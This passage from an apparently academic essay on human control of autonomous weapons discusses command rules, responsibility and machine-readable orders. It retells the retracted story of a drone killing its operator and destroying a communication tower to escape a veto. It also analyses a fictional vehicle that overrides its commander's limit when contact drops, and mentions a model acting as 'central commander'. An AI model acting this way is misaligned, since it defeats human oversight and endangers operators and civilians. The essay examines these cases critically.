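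The plan could still be out of date, for example if the operator has seen the boat laying mines in the convoy's path. Under mission command, a human subordinate who knew this might depart from the plan to serve its purpose. The operator can instead ask the commander to change the plan, but only if the vessel reports immediately that it is not carrying out the order. Otherwise, the operator could believe that the vessel was chasing the boat when it had never left the convoy. Anscombe raises a related puzzle about someone who directs a project without seeing it and knows what is being done by having ordered it. She asks what this knowledge amounts to if nobody carries out the orders.

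Now suppose several boats approach at speed and the vessel's software classifies them as attackers. The plan is to destroy attackers. The operator looks through binoculars, sees families on the decks, and orders the vessel to hold fire. This order conflicts with the plan, which is more distal. Read literally, rule 1 excludes the order, so the vessel attacks.

The law is even more distal and forbids attacks on civilians, but that doesn't help here because the software has misclassified the boats and so detects no conflict between the plan and the law. Only the operator's order could have given the weapon the correct information, and rule 1 blocks that order.

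The rules work better for cars because a driver's distal reasons, such as arriving safely and obeying traffic law, usually call for more caution than the proximal ones. A military plan is also a distal reason, but it may call for killing, so ranking reasons by distance may not make a weapon more cautious.

A well-known story about a drone has a similar structure. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a London conference about a simulated drone that was learning to destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. The operator sometimes said no, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat" (quoted in Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*), so it killed the operator. In Hamilton's account, further training taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the operator's communication tower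 instead.

None of this happened, even in a simulation. PolitiFact reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a correction on 2 June 2023 in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. It describes an imagined machine that puts its goal above a person's refusal, so the refusal is only an obstacle to it. The convoy vessel would have no reason to attack its operator, because rule 1 would let it ignore her.

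### Letting any refusal stop an attack

One repair is to treat attacking and holding fire differently. If any authorised person refuses an attack, the vessel does not carry it out, however proximal or distal that person's reason is. The two rules still govern everything else. The vessel still does not chase the retreating boat, because the commander's plan rules that out, and it now spares the families. Its response then depends on the kind of action as well as on how distal each reason is.

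The rules also need a smaller repair. Suppose the plan sends the vessel south of an island, the rules of engagement close the southern channel because it runs through neutral waters, and the operator orders the vessel north. The operator's order conflicts with the plan, and the plan conflicts with the rules of engagement. Rule 1, read literally, excludes both the order and the plan, which leaves the vessel with no course. Designers can avoid this by starting with the most distal reason and testing each nearer one only against those not already excluded. The rules of engagement then exclude the plan, and the operator's order stands.

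If any refusal can stop an attack, an operator who mistakes boats full of explosives for boats full of refugees could leave the crews of the supply ships in danger. This rule assumes that wrongly attacking is worse than wrongly holding fire. That is often true, but when a missile is approaching a crowded ship, wrongly holding fire may kill more people. A commander could reasonably exempt missile interception from the rule, since shooting down a missile rarely puts civilians at comparable risk.

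Each extra person who can refuse an attack also adds a chance of error. If five people can each stop an attack, and each independently blocks 2 per cent of justified attacks, only about 90 per cent of justified attacks will go ahead (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). An enemy who can forge a single refusal can also stop the vessel from attacking. An armed force would therefore have to limit who can refuse, which raises the wider question of whose authority should prevail.

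Jamming is a harder problem because it can keep the operator's refusal from reaching the vessel. If the vessel holds fire whenever it receives no reply, the enemy can disarm it by jamming its link. If it treats silence as consent, jamming removes the operator's veto, much as the drone in Hamilton's story did by destroying the tower. A compromise would let the vessel return fire while the link is down but not start an attack. This would give the convoy some protection, but the operator still could not intervene if a boat with a gunman aboard was also carrying families.

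### Whether machines can recognise reasons

All of this assumes that something in the system can recognise reasons and notice when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that this requires a grasp of meaning that machines might not have in the near future. They reply that the system includes people, who can recognise the reasons and conflicts, and that designers can also build what people recognise into the technology beforehand.

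The convoy case partly supports them. The vessel does not need to understand tricks or tactics to avoid giving chase, because the commander understood them and limited how far it may go from the convoy. When the boats carrying families approach, the operator recognises the reason to spare them.

But human recognition is useful only if it can change what the weapon does. Under a literal reading of rule 1, the vessel attacks the boats even though a person in the system knows that there are families on them. The reply therefore counts against using this algorithm for weapons, a use that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio never proposed. The reply is also weaker when the link fails, because the system must then rely on what its designers and commander anticipated.

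The objection is weaker than it was in 2019, since software can now read an order in ordinary language and compare it with a written plan. It is easy to notice that "hold fire" contradicts "destroy attackers", but it can be harder to tell a real conflict from an apparent one, as another of Bratman's examples shows. Someone plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each, and knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one.

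An operator might hedge in the same way. Suppose the plan is to find a submarine in the southern channel, and the operator sends a spare drone north in case the submarine went that way. The two searches cannot both find it. A program that counted this as a conflict would apply rule 1 and cancel the northern search, although the commander would probably have welcomed that search. To avoid this mistake, the program would need the commander's reason for searching the southern channel, which an order that only names the channel does not include.

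## Whose reasons count, and who answers for the result

The reasons guiding the vessel that guarded the convoy came from an operator, a commander, the commander's superiors and states. The list could be longer under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which leaves open whose reasons count. The choice matters most when those on the list disagree, and it affects who has to answer if the weapon kills somebody it should have spared.

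### The candidates

The operator is the obvious candidate, being often the only person who can see that something has changed, as with the families on the decks, but may know little about the wider plan. The commander knows the purpose of the operation and has authority over it, but may be far away and relying on information that is hours old. The planners on the commander's staff, such as intelligence analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists, may study a target more closely than anyone else, but they finish their work before the weapon sets out.

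Designers influence a weapon's behaviour in the most detail, because they choose what it learns from and what it can recognise. But they work years before any attack and cannot know its circumstances. The manufacturer has its own reasons, including profit, reputation and a wish to keep its products out of certain uses. The state makes the law and answers to other states for breaking it, but its reasons are usually too general to settle whether to fire on a particular boat.

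Authority, knowledge of the scene and knowledge of the machine therefore rarely belong to one person. This was true before anyone built autonomous weapons.

### A pilot in cloud and rain

Ekelhof (2019) complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. To show how armed forces control the use of force, the paper described an ordinary air strike in which a fighter pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain.

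Before take-off the pilot receives a briefing package. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, advice on which weapons to use and how many, the points the bombs should hit, and the weather forecast. The estimate puts the risk to civilians as low if the pilot takes certain precautions. The bombs steer themselves by GPS. The mission then has six steps:

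1. Find: the coordinates are already in the navigation systems of the aircraft and the bombs, so the pilot only has to fly to where the bombs can reach the compound.
2. Fix: the pilot has to confirm that this is the right target, but cannot see it and relies on the onboard systems and the planners' earlier checks.
3. Track: the compound does not move, so the pilot just stays within range.
4. Target: the attack must comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Legal and military experts have already approved it, and the weather prevents the pilot from updating the estimate of collateral damage.
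5. Engage: the computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs guide themselves to the compound.
6. Assess: the pilot cannot see what the bombs hit, so ground forces may have to find out.

The pilot was in the loop, but the planners made nearly all the moral judgments. If a family had taken shelter in the compound an hour earlier, the pilot would still have bombed it. Ekelhof therefore looks for control in the military organisation as a whole. She had already criticised the debate's narrow focus in a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

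The case is weak evidence that pilots in general add little, because the target was fixed, the planners had time and the pilot couldn't see through the cloud. On a clear day the same pilot might notice a school bus at the gate. Even in cloud, a pilot can respond to a recall over the radio or realise that the coordinates are on the wrong side of a river.

### Umbrello's two levels

In 2021 the philosopher Steven Umbrello combined Ekelhof's account with the tracking and tracing conditions by distinguishing two levels of control. At the operational level, planners choose the target, the area, the weapon and the acceptable risk to civilians. These choices set the weapon's limits and the intentions it should serve. At the design level, engineers make the weapon respond to those intentions. Planners need to know how a weapon behaves to choose it responsibly, and engineers need to know how planners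 work to determine what it should respond to. Umbrello therefore wants planners to join the design teams.

He applies this to a weapon that kills civilians. If the civilians died inside the planned area, and the planners had accepted that level of harm as proportionate, the deaths trace back to the briefing. If the weapon did far more harm than the plan allowed, investigators should ask whether its designers had made it as responsive as possible to the planners' intentions. If the designers had not, using the weapon at all was unlawful.

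Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic when both levels are in place, because a weapon that picks its own targets still works within somebody's plan. Soldiers also work within plans, and he cites the US Defense Science Board's 2012 remark that there are no fully autonomous soldiers either. He thinks more autonomy could increase human control if it made a weapon more sensitive to its commanders' reasons.

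The comparison with soldiers does not establish this. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about the choices a plan leaves open. For example, a plan to destroy the tanks in a valley does not settle whether the men climbing out of one are surrendering. Armies leave such choices to soldiers because soldiers can recognise a surrender. Whether a weapon can do so depends entirely on Umbrello's design level, and he describes what designers should aim for but does not show that they can achieve it.

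Umbrello makes an exception for ground weapons, which may face changing situations that nobody planned for, even inside their assigned area. They are also close enough to people to take in far more detail, so they have more decisions to make. He accepts that planning may not be enough to control them, and suggests designing them to respond to an officer on the ground or a commander supervising the mission. He prefers banning particular types of weapon to banning autonomy as such.

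The exception is sensible, but the distinction between ground and air doesn't quite fit its rationale. A drone hunting scattered tanks also encounters situations nobody planned for, while a gun guarding a sealed tunnel might not. A more relevant measure is how much can change between the last human judgment and the attack.

### Judgment spread over a weapon's life

The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, imagines an autonomous weapon killing six noncombatants and a public debate over whether the operator had meaningful control. The institute calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon's use in that area.

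Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides the decisions among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and the interface. If the data are unrepresentative, the weapon may systematically misidentify targets, so a breach of the principle of distinction can begin long before a battle. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and can restrict it to one area, one category of target or a limited time. Operators guide, watch and stop the weapon. They may have the least control because they get tired, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it.

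According to the article, commanders don't need to write code, just as armies don't expect them to know the physics of bullets. But they need to know how and under what conditions a weapon is likely to fail, and no testing can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts.

GIGA, a German research institute, is more pessimistic about this division of labour. It argues that when commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers share responsibility, none of them may understand or control the weapon well enough to be legally culpable. The two views are compatible, because spreading judgment over many people gives them more chances to prevent a bad attack but can also leave each with too small a part in it to deserve blame. An armed force can reduce that risk by deciding in advance who has the final say on each decision.

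### When a supplier and a commander disagree

Members of an armed force settle most disagreements by rank, but a private supplier has no rank. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fought the AI company Anthropic in court over limits on the use of Anthropic's language model, Claude.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the defence department's work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous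 warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

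The dispute was more about who decides than about any particular weapon. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said in February that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August the California court set aside one designation, partly because it found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had similarly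 argued in the department's favor that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, and records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

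Whether software tracks a supplier's reasons depends on how the supplier's limits take effect. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If a commander had broken the contract, its terms would not have changed how the software behaved.

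If a supplier trained a model to refuse certain attacks, the supplier's reasons would affect what happened in battle, whatever the contract allowed. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court's majority, which pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

A rule that favours the more distal reasons on the proximity scale would let the wrong party prevail. A supplier's general limit is more distal than a commander's plan, so the supplier would rank above the commander. A company has no authority over a military operation, and Anthropic itself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

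The case against a supplier's veto is strongest when the commander learns of it too late. Suppose drones are guarding a field hospital, and an update from their supplier prevents them from firing on armed attackers unless a person approves each shot. The commander's plan relied on weapons that no longer behave as expected. If the supplier had disclosed the limit beforehand, the commander could have posted soldiers there instead.

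A supplier's reasons deserve more weight when they concern what its product can do. A company that knows its software confuses ambulances with troop carriers has information the commander needs. If the company simply objects to a war, it can refuse the contract, but its objection gives it no authority to secretly change a weapon after delivery. Anthropic's position combined a judgment about reliability with one about values.

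It would be reasonable for suppliers to state their limits before a sale and change nothing afterwards without the commander's knowledge. This would work only if suppliers could state those limits safely. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position has an incentive not to disclose weaknesses that commanders need to know about.

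### The tracing condition

Knowing a weapon's weaknesses is also part of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying a system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects.

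The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Tracing is harder when many people made the earlier choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which take over in a split-second emergency. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that such a system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot neglects this duty and the system then prevents them from avoiding a collision, the pilot may be responsible for it. Designers have a duty to make the check possible. By the same reasoning, a commander should find out before launch whether a weapon can recognise a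 surrender, and a manufacturer that conceals the answer takes on some of the responsibility.

Roorda thinks existing NATO targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons act as intended, and commanders who ignore them will clearly be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon but cannot guarantee that they do.

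Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, says a general would have to consider, among other things, the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, and how much supervision it needs. The general would also have to know whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. A general who cannot judge these things may be legally obliged to take responsibility and still not meet the tracing condition.

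The condition can fail even if all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere, because at least one person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. In one of their examples, the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide where to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody has trained them properly.

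The words "in a position to understand" don't make clear whether a careless person meets the condition. A commander who never opened the test report was still in a position to understand the weapon, and so seems to meet the condition despite being negligent. That is acceptable if the aim is to find somebody to blame. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and merely having access to the report doesn't ensure that.

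A system can meet either condition without the other. The table gives a case for each combination. Three are adapted from examples by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and the one about a weapon whose makers are gone is hypothetical.

| | Tracing condition met | Tracing condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking condition met** | A commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for a deliberate unlawful attack. | A weapon follows its commander's reasons, but its makers are gone and nobody left can find out what it can do. |
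| **Tracking condition not met** | A ship's missile defence identifies missiles by model and lets an enemy missile through. The captain knew of the fault and accepted the risk. | The programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility. The commanders feel responsible but don't know its limits, and it attacks civilians. |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the unlawful attack as meeting both conditions, although it is disputable whether it meets the tracking condition. The captain can be responsible even though the missile defence failed to track the captain's reasons, much as the drunk driver is responsible for a car that nobody was properly controlling. So finding someone to blame does not show that the weapon was under meaningful human control.

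### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap in 2004. He was writing about machines that learn from experience, whose makers and users cannot predict everything they will do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to blame the machine. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

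1. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, the machine makes the decision and no human does.
2. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
3. A commander is not responsible for a decision that the weapon made.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, so no one bears the responsibility.
5. A war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

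Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

One could object to the first premise that, as in Ekelhof's air strike, a long chain of human decisions precedes any attack, whoever or whatever makes the last one. This is true, but it shows only that people contributed to the death, and every one of their decisions could have been reasonable. For example, an engineer may have chosen a set of training images years earlier, and whether she is to blame depends on what she had reason to expect.

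The drunk driver is a counterexample to the second premise, since people can be responsible for things they could no longer control. The driver is responsible even without having foreseen the particular crash. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable has chosen to risk other people's lives, so its unpredictability may make the commander more blameworthy. But drivers know that driving drunk is dangerous. If a weapon had passed thorough and varied tests, its commander might have had no comparable warning.

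Critics can cite command responsibility against the third premise. International criminal law holds military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Commanders can therefore be liable for decisions they did not make.

The doctrine of command responsibility covers an operator who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. It is a poor fit for the weapon's own actions, because a machine has no criminal intent and cannot stand trial, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch (2020) accepts that commanders and operators could be guilty if they deployed a weapon intending to commit a crime, but sees a serious accountability gap in other cases. Rethinking SLIC quotes Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack,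 who warn that highly autonomous weapons may displace soldiers from their traditional roles, making it harder to attribute unlawful acts to them or their commanders.

States could create a similar duty for machines, under which commanders would answer for failing to restrict or withdraw a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was likely to attack unlawfully. This would narrow the gap in responsibility more for later attacks than for the first, because a commander who had read the report of a first attack on surrendering soldiers and sent the same weapon out unchanged would have little excuse.

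Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed another response to the argument in 2015. Even if the machine cannot bear responsibility, they argued, a person of sufficiently high standing could accept it in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They compared this to signing a blank cheque.

An officer who accepts responsibility in advance can be obliged to explain what happened, resign or see that the victims' families receive compensation, and knowing this beforehand may encourage more careful testing. Guilt is harder to take on by agreement. If the officer could not have known that the weapon would bomb surrendering soldiers, the earlier promise does not make the officer guilty of murder. The officer would also meet only half of the tracing condition, having accepted responsibility without understanding the weapon.

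The fifth premise is also questionable. A bomb's tail fin can break despite careful inspection and send the bomb into a house, but few people think this possibility alone makes using bombs wrong. Sparrow could reply that the aircraft chose whom to kill and the broken fin did not. That reply relies on a separate belief that it is wrong to let a machine make that choice. Without that belief, the argument counts only against particular uses of autonomous weapons, such as sending one out when nobody involved both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it.

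## Giving a machine the commander's intent

Anyone accountable for a weapon needs a way to tell it what to do, including in situations nobody foresaw when the order went out. Armies have long had the same problem with human subordinates. Most Western forces now teach mission command as the solution, which leaves the method to the subordinate.

### Why purposes outlast plans

The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATO has since made mission command its overarching command philosophy. The American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand forces also endorse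 it, although armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

A list of steps is fragile because each step depends on the earlier ones having worked. If a plan has ten steps, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of still making sense when its turn comes, the chance that all ten will is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A purpose depends on fewer predictions, since the medical supplies have to reach the far bank by nightfall whether or not the bridge is standing. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of Goose Green, a battle of the 1982 Falklands War in which a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

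A purpose can also go out of date. If the field hospital on the far bank has moved, there is no point in crossing the river. Mission command works in such cases only because the subordinate can notice the change.

### What the subordinate adds

A statement of intent can be short because the subordinate already knows most of what it leaves out. A lieutenant looking for another way across the river has a rough idea of how much risk a supply run is worth. The lieutenant would not seize a village's only fishing boat, and would radio back if the enemy held the far bank. These judgments come from shared training, knowledge of the commander and ordinary decency, not from the order itself.

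Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one part of this, does not carry over to machines. A commander can have confidence in a machine that has proved reliable, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. They also warn against reading too much into a machine's behaviour. In their example, a supply vehicle stays close to the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers could easily take this for loyalty. The cause is a quirk in its reward function, which gives familiar data too much weight when the vehicle picks a beacon to follow. A commander could make a worse mistake by assuming that a weapon shares the unit's unwritten limits because it has kept to them so far.

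Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and authorised decision paths. Mission command lets commanders give soldiers shorter orders, but they have to spell out for machines much that soldiers would understand without being told.

### Order languages and ontologies

One way to make orders machine-readable is to write them in a battle management language, which has a fixed vocabulary and grammar so that software can interpret them unambiguously. An order typically states who is to do what, where, when and why. C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization issued in 2020, builds on these languages and gives command systems, simulations and robots a common format for orders and reports.

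In such a format, the order to the vessel guarding the convoy might read "escort vessel, screen, southern channel, 06:00 to 12:00, to enable the convoy's passage." Every program that follows the format will read the fields the same way, and can reject an order that lacks one. But the "why" here is only another task. It does not specify how much damage the passage would justify, or what the vessel should do if the convoy turns back.

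An ontology, a formal map of concepts and the relations between them, adds some of what is missing. Software can use it to draw conclusions that nobody entered explicitly. If the map links escorting to the ships under escort, the vessel's software can infer that the location of its task changes when those ships move. Hepworth and colleagues suggest using Onto4MAT, an ontology for teams of people and machines, to encode intent. Onto4MAT represents decisions, roles, effects, constraints and the justifications for them.

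The map still contains only the relations its designers thought of, and a designer is unlikely to think of one between supply runs and fishing boats. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) objects that early command ontologies, which matched each term to one robot function, required intensive manual design and could not handle ambiguous intent.

### Language models as translators

Large language models can take orders in ordinary language, including words that nobody has defined. Some designs use them for staff work at headquarters. With *COA-GPT* (2024), which the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored, staff describe a mission, the model drafts possible plans, and the staff and model revise them until the staff choose one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) would have a model extract the purpose, constraints and end state from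 a superior's written order. One of its sample end states is an enemy "neutralized within the operational area". Extracting that phrase accurately doesn't make it less vague, so the machine still has to work out whether soldiers who have surrendered count as neutralised.

Other designs turn commands directly into movements without recording their purpose. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, a user tells three drones to form a triangle around the centre, and the model returns three sets of coordinates. The coordinates don't include the reason for the triangle, so if one drone fails, they don't indicate whether the other two should form a line or go home.

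A model can also add things that the commander never said. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which is about commands to spacecraft, guards against this by telling the model to fill in only what the command supports and leave the rest blank. It tests the model by choosing the intended mission first and generating the command from it with a template, so the right answer is known exactly, which is not the case with real commanders.

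Translation tends to go wrong when orders are vague. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) found that a model misread instructions to a robot team mainly when they were underspecified. In one case, it read an instruction to change a task's priority as an instruction to add a task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of software agents on 69 families of system-administration tasks, varying how vague the instructions were but keeping the safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions were ambiguous about which target was meant, and cues about how far the damage could spread had little effect. These agents worked on computer systems, but an order to "deal with the boat by the pier" is ambiguous in the same way if there are two boats, and a careful subordinate would ask which one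 was meant.

Two experiments from May 2026 put stricter software around the model. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on flying simulated drones in missions such as covering an area, holding a formation and irrigating fields. A user stated the goal in plain language, and nobody intervened after that. On their own, the models were unreliable even on simple missions. Adding planning tools and automatic checks improved the results substantially. Developers have since released stronger models, which may need less help.

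*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model less freedom from the start. It expresses the mission's goals and rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the fire must be out before the rescue begins". Software works out which sequences the rules allow, the model proposes steps within them, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. The researchers simulated a disaster at a chemical plant, with one operator supervising 40 robots. The system completed 96 per cent of its tasks, compared with 76 per cent for the best earlier method tested.

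The system could also change its method to suit the purpose. One gas fire called for a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the robots fetched water instead. Water was already on the list of backups, so this was less inventive than a lieutenant finding a ford. The operator also made 140 inputs in an 11-minute run, or about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify what the robots had seen, which a commander cut off by jamming could not do. Finally, a rule in ordinary temporal logic is either kept or broken, so the notation cannot express that one rule matters more than another, or when breaking one would be worth it.

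Another safeguard is to have a person approve the translation. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), the operator sees a plain summary of the plan, the model's reasoning and the code, and must confirm before anything runs. The paper claims that this completely removes the risk of the model's errors reaching the robots. That claim is too strong, because the operator can miss errors.

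In the most extreme case, the model no longer translates anyone's intent. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) describes a model that has evolved from an interpreter into "a central commander". Such a model might win more simulated battles, but the vehicles would then act largely on its own intentions.

### The Pentagon's contest for plain-language control

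The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) opened a contest in January with up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. Commanders would give orders by voice, text or touch, and firms would have to complete each round to enter the next. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order for vehicles to stay put and save battery unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. The order does not define a threat or specify what to do when one crosses the line. The contest rules also require the software to cope with broken links and to show operators what the vehicles can hear and do, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

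Some AI companies tried to limit their role to translating commands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would convert spoken commands into digital instructions and play no part in targeting. Anthropic proposed a similar role, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, but the Pentagon did not select it. Google passed the selection but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

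These arrangements separate translation from targeting less clearly than they appear to. A program that turns "threat" into a list of things for sensors to look for makes part of the targeting decision, even if a different program aims the weapon.

Breaking Defense reported that testing was planned to last about six months. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department announced on 19 November 2026 that it had "advanced" the programme, but it named no winners and promised results when the contest ends. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how well any entry interpreted its orders.

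### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control as the standard, and they illustrate it with a fictional story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery at once. Enemy missiles prevent aircraft from coming, so the commander entrusts the soldier to an unarmed, uncrewed ground vehicle and explains the priorities, limits and end state aloud.

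The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the vehicle. The second runs under trees, but debris may block it. The third is the best hidden, but it is steep and slow and could exhaust the vehicle's power. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle is to notify the commander with a recommendation.

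The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, and the vehicle tells the commander, who agrees. Then it comes to a fallen tree. The way round would add 7 per cent, so it messages the commander, but the message does not get through. The vehicle sends another saying it will go ahead, relaxes its limit and takes the detour. The commander receives the news during the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

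There is a good case that the vehicle followed the commander's intent. The 5 per cent figure existed to protect the soldier, who was stable, and the detour kept the vehicle hidden. On an hour's drive, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent is 72 seconds, and waiting at the tree for a signal could easily have taken longer. The order also required the vehicle only to notify the commander, not to wait for permission. Its literal wording set no limit on how far the vehicle could go.

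But Hepworth and colleagues treat the figure as a limit, and in their account the commander notes that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold. The detour made a breakdown more likely, and the vehicle weighed that risk against delay although the commander had asked to be consulted. The later approval shows only that the vehicle's choice matched the commander's view. If the commander had just learned of an enemy patrol on the detour, the vehicle would have set off anyway, so during the blackout it was not tracking the commander's current reasons.

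The vehicle therefore served the commander's purpose but replaced one of the commander's limits with its own judgment. Hepworth and colleagues are probably right that a good human subordinate would have done the same. The rule behind the choice is more worrying, as it gave the vehicle more freedom because it had lost contact. For an ambulance the likely harm is a bad detour, but an armed vehicle following the same rule would have the most freedom to attack when nobody could correct it.

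The story also shows that a number can sound clear and still be ambiguous. If the 7 per cent comes on top of the earlier slowdown, the total delay is 9 to 10 per cent. But the slowdown may not count, because slowing down is not leaving the route. A sergeant would know that the commander cared about when the soldier reached surgery, and so would add up every delay.

Hepworth and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the story than it can support. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether the principle of commander's intent applies to machines. They change the answer to "yes", citing both recent advances in AI and the story. But the vehicle in the story understands its orders because they wrote it that way. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have not measured, or even defined, the machine's side of a shared understanding.

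### Deciding in advance

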